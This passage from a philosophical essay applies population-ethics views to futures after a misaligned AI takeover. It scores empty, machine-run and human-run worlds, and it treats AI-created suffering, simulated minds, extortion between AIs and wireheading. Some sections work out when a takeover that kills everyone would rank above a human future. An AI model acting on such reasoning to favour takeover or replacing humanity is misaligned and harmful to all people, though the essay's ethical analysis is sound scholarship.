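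Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this more plausible than earlier accounts, but argue that it relies on a further asymmetry that Frick leaves unexplained. Under his requirement, failure counts against creating someone, but success never counts in favor. Frick grants that the requirement is lopsided and relies on the five-step argument to justify it. A forum post, *Against Conditional Beneficence*, objects that this reasoning conflates the idea that we should benefit people for their own sake with the idea that we have reason to benefit them only if they exist. Someone who wants to benefit people for their own sake could still think that a person benefits from being brought into existence with a happy life. That seems right, so Frick's first step supports his conclusion much less than it first appears to.

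### Offsetting miserable lives with happy ones

Real futures would add both happy and miserable people, and the asymmetry alone does not settle how to score a mixture. On a hard form of the view, good lives never offset bad ones, so only the suffering in bad lives counts. On a soft form, good lives can offset bad ones but add nothing beyond that, so we subtract suffering from happiness and treat any positive result as zero.

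| Future | (happiness, suffering) | Hard form | Soft form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cosmos | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Non-sentient AI cosmos | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Grim AI cosmos | (200, 300) | −300 | −100 |
| Content AI cosmos | (495, 5) | −5 | 0 |
| Human-run future | (1,000, 10) | −10 | 0 |

The hard form gives the same scores as absolute negative utilitarianism, so it also ranks a universe of unconscious machines above a mostly happy human future. Under the soft form, only the miserable AI-run universe is worse than an empty one.

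Critics of the asymmetry have often assumed the hard form. Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry favors human extinction, because among billions of future people a few would surely be miserable, while the happiness of the rest "would count for nothing". Mogensen replies that the argument assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing, and he gives an example in which that assumption fails.

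Suppose Afryea exists alone, at a welfare level of 5. By the asymmetry, adding Beom-seok and Csaba at a level of 1 each does not make things worse. Now suppose Beom-seok is at −1 instead and Csaba is at 5. This looks like an improvement, since Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses two. If it is, the result is also no worse than Afryea existing alone, because it improves on an outcome that was no worse. Adding a bad life along with a good one therefore need not make things worse, even though adding the good life by itself would have been neutral.

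A defender of the hard form can reject the trade between Beom-seok and Csaba, though few people would object to it with numbers this small. If Beom-seok were tortured, however, anyone who accepts a threshold like the one Ord describes would deny that Csaba's gain made up for the torture. Mogensen's example supports offsetting for mildly bad lives but doesn't settle whether the worst lives can be offset.

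Thomas also favors letting good lives offset bad ones to some extent, using Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that merely justify doing it. In Thomas's example, Adam, who stands for the current generation, can exist alone or alongside Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, who would have a slightly bad one. The good lives can't make it obligatory to create the three, but Thomas finds it fairly plausible that they make it permissible. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* develops a similar view, on which happiness gives us a permitting reason to create a life but never a requiring one.

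### Suffering inside good lives

The scores change when each life contains both happiness and suffering. Suppose the human-run future consists of a thousand people, each with 1 unit of happiness and a hundredth of a unit of suffering. The totals are still (1,000, 10), but nobody has a life that is bad overall. Under the hard form, this future therefore scores 0 instead of −10, the same as the silent machines, so the hard form no longer agrees with absolute negative utilitarianism. Benatar counts a harm to each of the thousand people.

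Mixing also improves the grim AI cosmos. If each of its hundred minds has 2 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, every life is bad by 1 unit, and the hard score rises from −300 to −100. The position of the neutral point matters a great deal, because a small shift could turn billions of lives that count for nothing into lives that count as bad.

Frick defends offsetting within a life by comparing it to a tennis match. A professional who plays an amateur would be embarrassed to lose but would gain no glory by winning. He will certainly lose some points, but that is no reason to refuse the match if he will score enough to win. In the same way, the good things in a life can cancel the bad things without giving anyone a reason to create that life. McMahan found it strikingly ad hoc that good things should only cancel bad ones, since for existing people they also give us reasons to act. Frick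 answers that his account of conditional reasons already explains the difference.

A defender of the hard form must also explain why good things can make up for bad ones within a life but not between lives. The usual explanation is that within a life, the person who suffers also gets the compensation, whereas someone whose whole life is miserable gains nothing from the happiness of strangers in another galaxy.

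### Eight billion deaths

Most asymmetry views count the deaths in a takeover heavily, because they are neutral only about creating new people. Sotala and Gloor describe this outlook as the view that never being created is not intrinsically bad, but being killed against one's wishes is bad. Even Benatar's argument is about whether a life is worth starting, and a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing.

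Thomas also begins by comparing the roughly eight billion people that extinction within the next century would kill with the 10^16 or more future lives it might prevent. If we go by total welfare, a one-in-a-million chance of those future lives might be worth as much as the welfare of everyone now alive. Under the asymmetry, the deaths still count against extinction, but the absence of future happy lives does not.

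On the hard form, though, the miserable lives in a human-run future still count. The table shows how many there would be in futures of 10^16 and 10^20 people.

| Share of miserable lives | Among 10^16 lives | Among 10^20 lives |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| One in a million | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| One in ten billion | 10^6 | 10^10 |
| One in a trillion | 10^4 | 10^8 |

Suppose that a miserable life is as bad as a killing and that the AI leaves behind a universe with no sentient beings. Then the hard form ranks the takeover above the human-run future whenever that future would contain more than about 8 billion miserable lives, the number of people an AI could kill today. With 10^20 future lives, this means more than about one life in 12.5 billion would have to be miserable. With 10^16 future lives, the share would have to exceed about one in 1.25 million.

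A killing and a miserable life may not be equally bad. Everyone alive today will die eventually, so a takeover deprives each person of their remaining years and also wrongs them. If we count one killing as equal to a thousand miserable lives, the break-even share for 10^20 lives rises to one in 12.5 million, which is still only 640 miserable lives among 8 billion people. Someone who accepts the hard form and expects a very large future must therefore prefer this takeover unless they give killing enormous extra weight or expect humanity to abolish miserable lives almost completely.

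The verdict changes on the soft form, which lets happy lives offset miserable ones. There, 10^20 mostly happy lives cancel 10^10 miserable ones, so the human-run future scores 0 and the deaths count decisively against the takeover. If happy and miserable lives are equally intense, the human-run future falls below zero only when more than half of its lives are miserable. If misery is a thousand times as intense as happiness, it falls below zero when more than about one life in a thousand is miserable. In either case, any miserable minds that the AI created would count against the takeover in addition to the deaths.

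### Neutrality that swallows harms

Broome objects to the soft form. If "neutral" meant "equally good", a world with Afryea alone at 5 would be exactly as good as one that also contained Beom-seok at 5, and exactly as good as one that also contained him at 6. The two worlds with Beom-seok would then be equally good, even though one is better for him and worse for nobody. To avoid this, a defender has to say that adding a good life makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. The zeros in the soft column therefore do not all mean "equally good". The human-run future and the content AI cosmos are each neither better nor worse than the empty cosmos, but one of these two could still be better than the other.

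This kind of neutrality is what Broome calls greedy, meaning that adding a supposedly neutral life can cancel out a loss to someone else. If Afryea is alone at 5, adding Beom-seok at 1 does not make things worse. Moving both of them to 4 is then an improvement, since total welfare rises from 6 to 8 and they share it equally. So a world with both at 4 is no worse than a world with Afryea alone at 5, even though Afryea has lost a unit and the only other change was supposed to be neutral.

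With more newcomers, the same argument permits a larger loss to Afryea. If she starts at 5 and four newcomers are at 1 each, total welfare is 9, and moving all five people to 2 raises it to 10. Afryea loses three of her five units, yet the result still counts as no worse than her existing alone. If her loss stands for a life cut short, the newcomers could be the happy minds of the content AI cosmos. By the same steps, a takeover that killed many people and then created vast numbers of happy minds could be no worse than a future in which today's people lived out their lives and had no descendants. Anyone who accepted the asymmetry because existing people should come first will find this conclusion hard to accept.

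Adding new lives can cancel out benefits in the same way. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok is added at 1. A world with both at 5 would be better than this outcome, but by neutrality it is no better than Afryea alone at 5. So the overall change is not an improvement either, even though Afryea gains. Mogensen infers that defenders of the asymmetry may struggle to show that human survival is good, even if every future life is worth living and survival has some further value of its own.

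Broome concludes that adding good lives is not neutral after all. Several of his critics would rather accept that something bad plus something neutral need not be bad. Thomas offers a third option, in which good new lives can offset bad new ones but cannot justify any cost to existing people. To compare two outcomes, he adds up three things:

- the effect on people who exist in both outcomes;
- the difference in welfare between the other people in each outcome, up to the number that the two outcomes have in common;
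- the welfare of any surplus people in the larger outcome, but only if it is negative.

By calling this view "hard", Thomas means only that creating good lives cannot justify harms to independently existing people. On his rule, we ought to choose a world with only Afryea, at 5, over one with both Afryea and Beom-seok at 4, because in the second world she would lose a unit and he would be a surplus person with a good life. We also ought to choose both at 4 over Afryea at 5 and Beom-seok at 1. Yet we may choose either Afryea alone at 5 or Afryea at 5 with Beom-seok at 1. No ordinary ranking has this pattern, so Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can also fail to form a ranking, as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

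The rule protects existing people from AI takeover less than it seems to. If the AI leaves no feeling minds behind, the deaths count against the takeover, but the absence of happy descendants doesn't. But if the AI creates 10^20 minds in place of 10^20 human descendants, the second part of the rule compares the two groups. Even a tiny advantage in average happiness for the AI minds, multiplied by 10^20, could outweigh eight billion deaths. Thomas includes the second part to solve the non-identity problem, which is to explain why we ought to prefer having a happier child to having a different, less happy one.

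### Risk

No one can know in advance which lives will turn out miserable. Frick imagines prospective parents who have a 999 in 1,000 chance of a happy child and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a child whose condition makes life miserable. They could not defend their choice to the miserable child by saying that the odds had been in its favor, because that child could only have existed with the condition. Frick therefore discounts each possible child's complaint by how unlikely that child is to exist and suffer. He then compares it with the burden on people if morality forbade them to have children, and judges that their claim is stronger. Because he compares individual complaints without adding them up, a future with 10^10 miserable lives could pass his test one birth at a time. Someone who thinks the number of miserable lives matters will consider this far too permissive.

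Thomas proposes three principles for a theory that can handle any risky choice. First, a choice should not depend on which state of the world brings a person a given pair of results, as long as the probabilities stay the same. Second, it should not depend on which people get which results, as long as the number of people getting each result in each state stays the same. Third, it should not change if the number of people with each set of interests at stake is multiplied by the same factor. Thomas proves that, given these principles, a theory's implications for choices without risk determine its implications for risky ones. His own rule keeps its form under risk, but uses expected numbers of people and expected welfare instead of actual ones.

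Whether we average before or after applying the asymmetry makes a large difference for the five futures. Suppose survival gives a 90 percent chance of the human-run future, with a net total of 990, and a 10 percent chance of a future as bad as the grim AI cosmos, at −100. If we apply the soft form to each outcome and then average, the good outcome scores 0 and the bad one −100, for an expected score of −10. Survival then looks worse than an empty universe, because the bad outcome lowers the score and the good one adds nothing to offset it. Under Thomas's method, we average first and get an expected total of 881. Since that is positive, the new lives count neither for nor against survival.

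Averaging first avoids a conclusion that most people would reject, but it also lets happiness in one possible future offset misery in another. If the bad future happens, its inhabitants will not benefit from the happiness of people who might have existed instead. Scoring each outcome first gives their suffering more weight, but then even remote risks can dominate the verdict. With 10^20 future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance that all of them will be miserable amounts to 10^11 expected miserable lives, more than twelve times the number of people alive today.

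### Survival and extinction

Thomas does not think the asymmetry gives a compelling reason to favor extinction, because the good lives in a mixed future can justify creating it. But he thinks the asymmetry makes the absence of future people a much less important objection to extinction than the deaths of people now alive. The long-term future still matters, since many asymmetry views would require the current generation to make sacrifices to improve future lives in certain ways, and a great many would support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad lives.

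If an extinction that killed nobody were wrong, deaths could not explain why. Frick discusses a thought experiment by Jonathan Glover in which everyone alive could take a drug that makes them infertile but blissfully happy. Humanity would end with the present generation, and no one would be worse off. Glover thought it would still be wrong to take the drug, and many people agree. Knutsson (2015) reports the philosopher Christopher Meacham's reply that such cases lack force against the asymmetry because they bring in irrelevant considerations. Glover's case is harder to dismiss this way than most because it removes the deaths and the last generation's grief, but people may still be responding to the loss of art, knowledge and culture.

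Frick thinks that response is justified. He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a language or an animal species may be, and that we should respond by helping it survive. People can want an endangered culture to last without wanting it to have as many members as possible, so this argument doesn't support creating happy people just to increase their number. Frick allows that the reason to preserve humanity would give way if future lives became too bleak to be worth living. If those lives are good, this reason favors the human-run future over a universe of unfeeling machines, even though the soft form scores both at zero.

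## Views on which happiness can outweigh suffering

Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, so they score a future by subtracting its suffering from its happiness. The human-run future scores 990, the content AI cosmos 490 and the grim AI cosmos −100. The non-sentient AI cosmos still scores 0, which on this view is a loss of 990 units compared with the human-run future.

### Astronomical waste

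Nick Bostrom named this kind of loss in a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". Stars give off energy that could support enormous numbers of happy lives, and nearly all of it now goes unused. This gives utilitarians a reason to develop the technology to settle space quickly, but Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed. If the reachable resources last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes about 1 percent of them, which is no worse than a 1 percent risk of losing everything. He therefore urged utilitarians to put reducing existential risk first, meaning the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, later writers mostly use the phrase for expansion that fails or goes wrong, a sense in which galaxies full of unfeeling factories are as much of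 a waste as empty ones.

Sotala and Gloor point out that for a classical utilitarian, 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. An even gamble between the two is therefore worth exactly as much as an empty universe. If the happy outcome has a 51 percent chance, the gamble is better than an empty universe by the equivalent of 2 × 10^18 happy lives. A classical utilitarian will still always want to avoid a future in which misery predominates over all of time.

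Classical utilitarians give humans no special weight, though. If the cosmos of content AIs were a little more than twice its size in the example, it would outscore the human-run future. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary hostile to utilitarianism, warns that AIs able to turn resources into pleasure very efficiently would give utilitarians a reason to replace humanity with them. It cites a proposal by Carl Shulman and Bostrom to give such AIs 99.99 percent of resources and leave humans 0.01 percent. That division would take very little from the AIs, so a utilitarian has only a weak reason to refuse humans their share. The commentary warns, however, that a real choice might not include such a compromise.

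### Barnett's challenge

The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that utilitarians can justify valuing misaligned AI takeover at roughly zero, as MacAskill does. A misaligned AI would probably build its own civilization, whose members might be conscious, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe empty. He argues that a utilitarian who prefers aligned AI needs to show either that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious or that they are more likely to fill the universe with conscious beings.

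He finds little support for the first claim. Humans and octopuses are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He thinks this suggests that consciousness evolved more than once and is not a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process information that way whatever its goals.

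Barnett finds the second claim more plausible, because some humans do want to create as much happiness as possible. But few people are utilitarians, and apart from having children, people mostly bring conscious creatures into existence for some other purpose, such as food. He expects people with aligned AI to spend their resources mainly on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs doing the work were conscious would then depend on efficiency, just as it would under a misaligned AI. He tentatively concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though he still thinks it is clearly valuable for the people alive today.

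Critics doubt that most of the value would come from minds that exist as a by-product of economic activity. Computers running the best possible experiences might produce far more happiness than the same computers running a factory. If 1 percent of resources went to creating happiness deliberately, and produced a thousand times as much per unit as the rest, that 1 percent would produce about ten times as much happiness as the other 99 percent. Whether there were any utilitarians would matter more than how many there were, and they might buy computing power cheaply from people who cared more about owning land on Earth.

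Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that, on views where value grows in proportion to resources, the best uses of those resources are probably far better than almost all others. To achieve even half of the possible value, a future would have to use most of the resources it can reach, in nearly the best way. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. By this standard, a pleasant but unambitious human future would also be an enormous waste. This supports Barnett's argument if humans would never aim at the best uses, but weakens it if some of them would.

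One of Barnett's critics illustrates the disagreement with a toy model. Suppose a mind with human moral concepts could hold any of a million sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, and weights them equally. An AI that serves humanity then gives utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand, compared with an expected weight of one in a million for an AI that draws its values at random from the million.

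Barnett replies that the same reasoning should make us worry about future generations of humans, whose values we can't fix either. He also thinks that creating good experiences is a simple enough goal that many kinds of conscious mind could arrive at it. The critic answers that humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and AIs may feel none of these.

The thousandfold gap in the model comes entirely from the assumption of a random draw, which is too pessimistic about AIs trained on human writing. But Barnett's argument needs more than shared concepts, since an AI can understand utilitarianism without caring about it. His argument gives good reason to be unsure how much a conscious AI civilization would be worth, but weaker support for the claim that it would be worth about as much as a human one. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he accepts that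 utilitarians would have a reason to delay AI if the AIs lacked morally relevant consciousness, or if misalignment led to immense suffering that a delay could help prevent. He does not dispute that either future would be a loss, but he does not think utilitarians have shown that misalignment would lead to them.

### Giving suffering extra weight

Weak negative utilitarianism holds that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. Its simplest form multiplies suffering by a weight *w*, so a future with happiness *H* and suffering *S* has the value *H* − *wS*. This future is as good as an empty universe when *w* = *H*/*S*. Classical utilitarianism is the case where *w* = 1.

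The table shows scores at several weights. The empty cosmos and the non-sentient AI cosmos score 0 at every weight.

| Weight *w* | Grim AI cosmos | Content AI cosmos | Human-run future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 490 | 990 |
| 10 | −2,800 | 445 | 900 |
| 100 | −29,800 | −5 | 0 |
| 101 | −30,100 | −10 | −10 |
| 1,000 | −299,800 | −4,505 | −9,000 |

Someone who thinks suffering matters ten times as much as happiness still ranks the human-run future far above the silent machines. The human-run future is better than nothing only if suffering matters less than 100 times as much as happiness, and the content AI cosmos only if it matters less than 99 times as much. Above 101 times, the content AI cosmos ranks above the human-run future, and the order is the same as under absolute negative utilitarianism.

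Unlike on the absolute view, the verdict on this view depends on how happy a future is. If humanity cut its suffering from 10 units to 1 and kept its 1,000 units of happiness, the break-even weight would rise to 1,000. The break-even weight is 9 for a future in which suffering makes up 10 percent of experience, 99 at 1 percent, and 999 at a tenth of a percent. Two people with the same weight can therefore disagree about a human future because one expects it to contain more suffering.

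Lukas Gloor thinks that preventing bad futures becomes the main concern for someone who considers reducing extreme suffering about 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, as important as creating optimized happiness. The example's break-even weight is also 100, but this is a coincidence, since its numbers are invented. Gloor's figure is about what to work on, which also depends on what is likely and what people can change. It compares the best and worst states that an advanced civilization could create, which may lie far beyond anything a human brain can feel. He warns that happiness and suffering have no "proper units", so a ratio means nothing until someone specifies what it compares.

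### Choosing the units

Ord thinks the lack of units for comparing happiness and suffering makes weak negative utilitarianism incoherent, or nearly so. He sees only two ways to put them on the same scale. If the scale measures how morally good or bad they are, a unit of each has equal importance by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If it measures how much they contribute to a person's own well-being, giving suffering extra weight can make a trade that benefits everyone count as bad. In his example, everyone gains by accepting 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, but if suffering counts 10 times as much, the trade scores −40.

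Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians face the same problem, since giving happiness and suffering equal weight also requires a common scale. He also doubts that anyone can measure the two without making value judgments. If so, people who seem to disagree about weights may instead disagree about amounts. One person might count 10 units of suffering in the human-run future and give it a weight of 100. Another might use a weight of 1 but judge the same suffering so severe that it comes to 1,000 units. Both give that future a score of 0.

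In a short video, Benthamite proposes a physical unit for happiness and suffering. One unit of happiness is the happiest brain that can be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the most miserable brain that can be built from the same number. This gives a meaning to the weight given to suffering, which is the number of the happiest brains needed to make up for one of the most miserable. It does not show that the two experiences are equally intense, and Shulman has also asked whether pleasure and pain take equal amounts of energy to produce.

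Ord's objection about trades is harder to answer. Knutsson argues that his everyday examples are poor ones, because a healthy person who runs for a bus may not be suffering at all, and exercise prevents suffering later. That is fair, but it doesn't help with a trade that does exchange suffering for a greater gain in happiness. A better answer is to limit where suffering gets extra weight. The website Socrethics distinguishes weak negative utilitarianism from a moderate form that gives suffering extra weight only when one person's happiness would have to compensate for another's suffering. Within a single life, the two count equally, so Ord's trade counts as an improvement. If the suffering in the human-run future is spread thinly over a thousand good lives, that future scores 990 whatever the weight.

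### Priority to the worst off

Prioritarianism also starts from whole lives, and holds that a given benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. A gain to a miserable person counts for more than the same gain to someone whose life is barely good, which counts for more than the same gain to someone whose life is wonderful. The extra weight therefore doesn't begin suddenly at the neutral point.

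Suppose, for example, that a life at welfare level *x* has the value 1 − *e*^(−*x*), one of many formulas with this property. A thousand people at a level of 1 then contribute about 632. If the 10 units of suffering in the human-run future are spread over ten people at −1, they subtract only about 17, and the future is clearly good. If one person at −10 bears them all, they subtract about 22,000, and the future is far worse than nothing. A formula that gave less extra weight to the worst off would reduce this gap, so it is hard to predict how someone will rank the five futures just from knowing that they are a prioritarian.

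Sotala and Gloor think a strong enough version of such a view, applied to every mind in the universe, would imply that we should mainly improve or prevent the worst lives. They add that future technology may deserve special attention because it could create states of mind worse than any biology now allows.

### Limits on the value of happiness

Someone can also reach a pessimistic verdict without giving suffering extra weight, by holding that more happiness adds little value once there is enough of it. Suppose happiness can add at most 8 units of value, both happy futures come close to this limit, and suffering counts in full. The content AI cosmos then scores about 3 and the human-run future about −2, so the silent machines rank between them.

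*No Easy Eutopia* finds that size alone can have a similar effect even when good and bad things have matching limits on their value. Suppose a civilization spans 10^22 stars, and one flourishing solar system is enough to get halfway to the limit on good things. If one part in 10^22 of the civilization's resources goes to bad things instead, that is a solar system's worth, enough to get halfway to the limit on bad things. The good things are already too close to their limit to compensate, so the future achieves less than half of the value it could have had. If the badness of suffering has no limit, as Moorhouse and MacAskill find plausible, a large enough future could have negative value overall.

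Subtracting bad things from good ones before applying the limit would avoid this result. But then, if happiness elsewhere exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, adding a single utopian solar system would turn a worthless universe into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that implausible too.

### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. Downside-focused views mainly recommend making bad futures less likely, while upside-focused views mainly recommend making very good ones more likely. The classification depends on facts as well as values. Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he thinks there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. He would count it as downside-focused if the future were almost certain to be terrible and there were no hope of filling it with happiness.

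This distinction depends on the size of the gaps between futures. For a classical utilitarian, turning an empty universe into the human-run future gains 990 units, while turning the grim AI cosmos into an empty universe gains only 100. As the weight on suffering rises, the first gap shrinks and the second grows, until they are equal at a weight of about 3.9. Someone with a weight of 10 would therefore rather prevent the grim future than secure the human-run one, if both were equally easy. If the same effort could shift fifty times as much probability toward the human-run future as away from the grim one, preventing the grim future would take priority only above a weight of about 63. Gloor thinks very good outcomes are much likelier than very bad ones, because people would try to bring about the good ones, while the worst would require things to go wrong in very specific ways.

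A reader on the forum where Gloor published this scheme objected that it groups together unlike views. An absolute negative utilitarian might welcome the end of the world, while a weak one might want humanity to survive and settle space. The weak view agrees with classical utilitarianism about the value of most outcomes, yet Gloor's scheme can place it with the absolute view. Gloor replied that moral views tend to fall into two clusters according to the work they recommend for influencing the far future, even when their reasons differ.

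His reply works for choosing what to work on, but the objection holds for ranking futures. In the example with equally easy options, everyone with a weight between about 3.9 and 100 prioritizes preventing the grim AI cosmos, yet still ranks the human-run future above a universe of unfeeling machines. People with lexical views share that priority but reverse the ranking.

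## How much suffering a misaligned AI might create

The same goal could lead to the non-sentient AI cosmos or to the grim one. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care how anything feels, so the suffering in its universe depends on what it builds to make paperclips. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, lists robot workers, factories, supercomputers and machinery for colonizing space among the things it might build. All of these might be unfeeling. But evolution has produced many sentient minds, which Gloor takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a capable mind also make it able to suffer. An AI with no objection to suffering would choose a design that can suffer for even the slightest advantage.

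Sotala and Gloor add that the AI might have no empathy to restrain it. Humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to an AI that already controls everything and has nothing to gain from caring about others.

The evidence from evolution is weak partly because natural selection works by small changes to existing animals, while an engineer can start from scratch. But at this scale, even a tiny share of resources matters. If one star can support 10^25 minds, the suffering workers supported by a single star would number more than 10^15 times the people alive today.

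### Worker robots and virtual scientists

In programming, a subroutine is a self-contained piece of code that does one task, such as calculating the area of a circle. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik extends the term to any part of a larger system that takes in information, processes it and produces a result. "Suffering subroutines" usually refers to parts too simple to speak up for themselves, but the term also covers fairly intelligent robots.

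In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik considers robots that build factories and do other physical work that nobody can program in advance. They would have to find their way around and avoid damage, and if they did this in ways similar to animals, they might feel something like stress or fear when things went wrong. The AI could switch off a robot's fear whenever it needed the robot to sacrifice itself, but a robot intelligent enough to care about its mission might still be distressed if it failed.

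The AI would also need to do research. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik imagines an AI that splits the search for a better theory of physics among many virtual research teams. The teams compete for computing power as scientists compete for grants. The AI might reward each discovery with a little pleasure, or keep the teams in constant discomfort that a discovery briefly relieves. If both designs worked equally well, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to choose the kinder one.

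Alice, a skeptical character in the dialogue, objects that all the parts of an AI serve a single goal, so they have no need to compete as animals do. If parts of the human brain compete, she attributes this to how the brain evolved. She also suggests that mathematics could replace much trial and error, because an AI that knows the payoffs and probabilities can sometimes calculate the best course of action without an agent that has to learn it.

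Tomasik replies that evolutionary methods are widely useful, and that some problems seem too specific to solve without computing the process in detail. He also doubts that suffering requires competition. Under global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts at once. An AI that coordinated many workers might need a similar kind of broadcasting. Tomasik notes that news organizations and stock exchanges also broadcast information this way, and he takes seriously the possibility that they are slightly conscious. Many people will conclude that broadcasting alone is not enough for consciousness.

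This route produces suffering on a large scale only if the AI needs many flexible agents, if the agents that take the fewest resources to build are conscious, and if making them unable to suffer would have some drawback for the AI. Gloor is unsure about the last condition because such workers may or may not perform best if they occasionally suffer.

### Simulated worlds

Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm to conscious minds that an AI simulates. To study human psychology, an AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through various situations and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate how common alien civilizations are and what they are likely to value. Each of these simulations might repeat the suffering of wild animals.

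Tomasik doubts that an AI could simulate whole planets exactly, because simulating a physical process with high precision seems to take more matter than the process itself. A supercomputer has vastly more atoms than a protein, yet it simulates the protein's folding far more slowly than the real protein folds. By this reasoning, an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds in such detail. He thinks it would more plausibly model most of a planet roughly and save the detail for important structures, such as the cells of living things. It might also run physical experiments that recreate the conditions of various planets to see whether life emerges.

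Whether anyone suffers in a rough simulation depends on what the AI leaves out. A model that tracks only the numbers of foxes and rabbits contains no rabbit that could feel pain, but one that follows individual nervous systems might. Suffering therefore arises this way only if the AI needs information that it can get only from detailed simulations, and if a simulated brain can suffer as a living one can. Tomasik supports the first condition with Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which implies that the only way to predict some complex systems is to run them step by step.

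The number of simulations would depend on what the AI wanted to know. Simulating ten thousand planets would be enough to estimate the share that develop life to within about one percentage point. But if only one planet in ten billion produces a civilization, the AI would have to simulate tens of billions of planets to study a handful of civilizations. Even ten thousand detailed simulations of Earth's history would contain about ten thousand times as much suffering as the original, which would count as an s-risk, and they would use a negligible part of a galaxy's resources.

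### Conflict and extortion

An AI could also create suffering minds, or threaten to, to extort another agent that cares about suffering. More intense suffering would put more pressure on that agent, so the AI would have a reason to make it as intense as possible. A war over resources between expanding AIs need not involve this kind of cruelty, and if neither side could feel, the fighting itself might cause no suffering.

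Extortion can lead to mass suffering only if the target cares about the victims and bargaining fails. An AI whose threat succeeds has no need to carry it out, and both sides would usually do better by settling. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), is concerned that AIs able to make binding commitments might still end up in catastrophic conflict.

In an example from the LessWrong version of the agenda, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand before finding out about the other's. The successors would then demand 120 percent in total, and neither could back down.

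DiGiovanni's proposed remedy is to change the agents' bargaining strategies in a way that makes every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. This could make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. But AIs, or the humans overseeing them, might already have made commitments that rule it out.

A misaligned AI might create suffering to extort agents that want to prevent it. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simpler goal to fall back on if its main goal proves unsafe. They warn that if this fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering to coerce the AI. A paperclip maximizer alone in the universe would have nobody to extort, and a rival that cared only about making staples would not respond to threats of torture. The danger is greater if several powerful AIs emerge on Earth or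 aliens are common, and at least one of these agents cares about suffering.

### Paperclip maximizers and paperclip protectors

Paperclips do not suffer, so any suffering under a paperclip maximizer would occur in what the AI built to help make them. Gloor infers that the amount of suffering may depend on opportunity cost, meaning what the AI gives up by using resources for one purpose instead of another. A paperclip maximizer gives up some paperclips whenever it uses resources for simulations or research, so it has a reason to keep such side computations to a minimum.

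A "paperclip protector", an AI whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, loses almost nothing by running another million simulations of possible threats. The same is true of an AI whose only goal is to maximize its own reward signal and which has learned to set that signal to the maximum, known as wireheading. Gloor tentatively concludes that AIs with easily satisfied goals could cause more suffering. If so, safety work on reinforcement learning, which trains AIs through rewards, could be especially valuable because it might prevent wireheading.

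Bostrom and Tomasik expect advanced wireheaders to colonize space so that they can protect their reward from aliens, check their basic beliefs about the world and look for ways to make the reward last longer. Tomasik thinks an AI that accepts the first good-enough plan is more likely to remain on Earth, provided it starts its search with simple plans.

The opportunity-cost argument depends heavily on how far the protector expands. The numbers in the table are invented, and the protector in it uses all of its stars for side computations.

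| AI | Stars controlled | Share used for side computations | Stars used for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | 10^22 | 0.1 percent | 10^19 |
| Protector that expands as far | 10^22 | 100 percent | 10^22 |
| Protector that stops after one galaxy | 10^11 | 100 percent | 10^11 |

The protector runs a thousand times as many side computations as the maximizer if both expand equally far, but only a hundred-millionth as many if the protector stops after one galaxy.

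An AI that protects a single paperclip may also run out of uses for its spare resources, since each new simulation makes the paperclip only slightly safer and each new machine could malfunction and damage it. A paperclip maximizer has good reason to keep doing useful research. A discovery that raised its output by 1 percent would justify using nearly 1 percent of its stars, or about 10^20. An AI with an easily satisfied goal may therefore devote a larger share of its resources to side computations than a maximizer would, without running more of them in total.

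A high opportunity cost can even make an AI more willing to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that pursues classical utilitarianism and accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. Such an AI might build colonization robots that suffer if a more humane design would take longer to develop. A protector is under less time pressure, so another agent could more easily persuade it to use humane designs. Gloor also thinks a protector might agree to make paperclips in return for benefits from a maximizer, which would give the protector's side computations an opportunity cost again.

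### Expertise and routine

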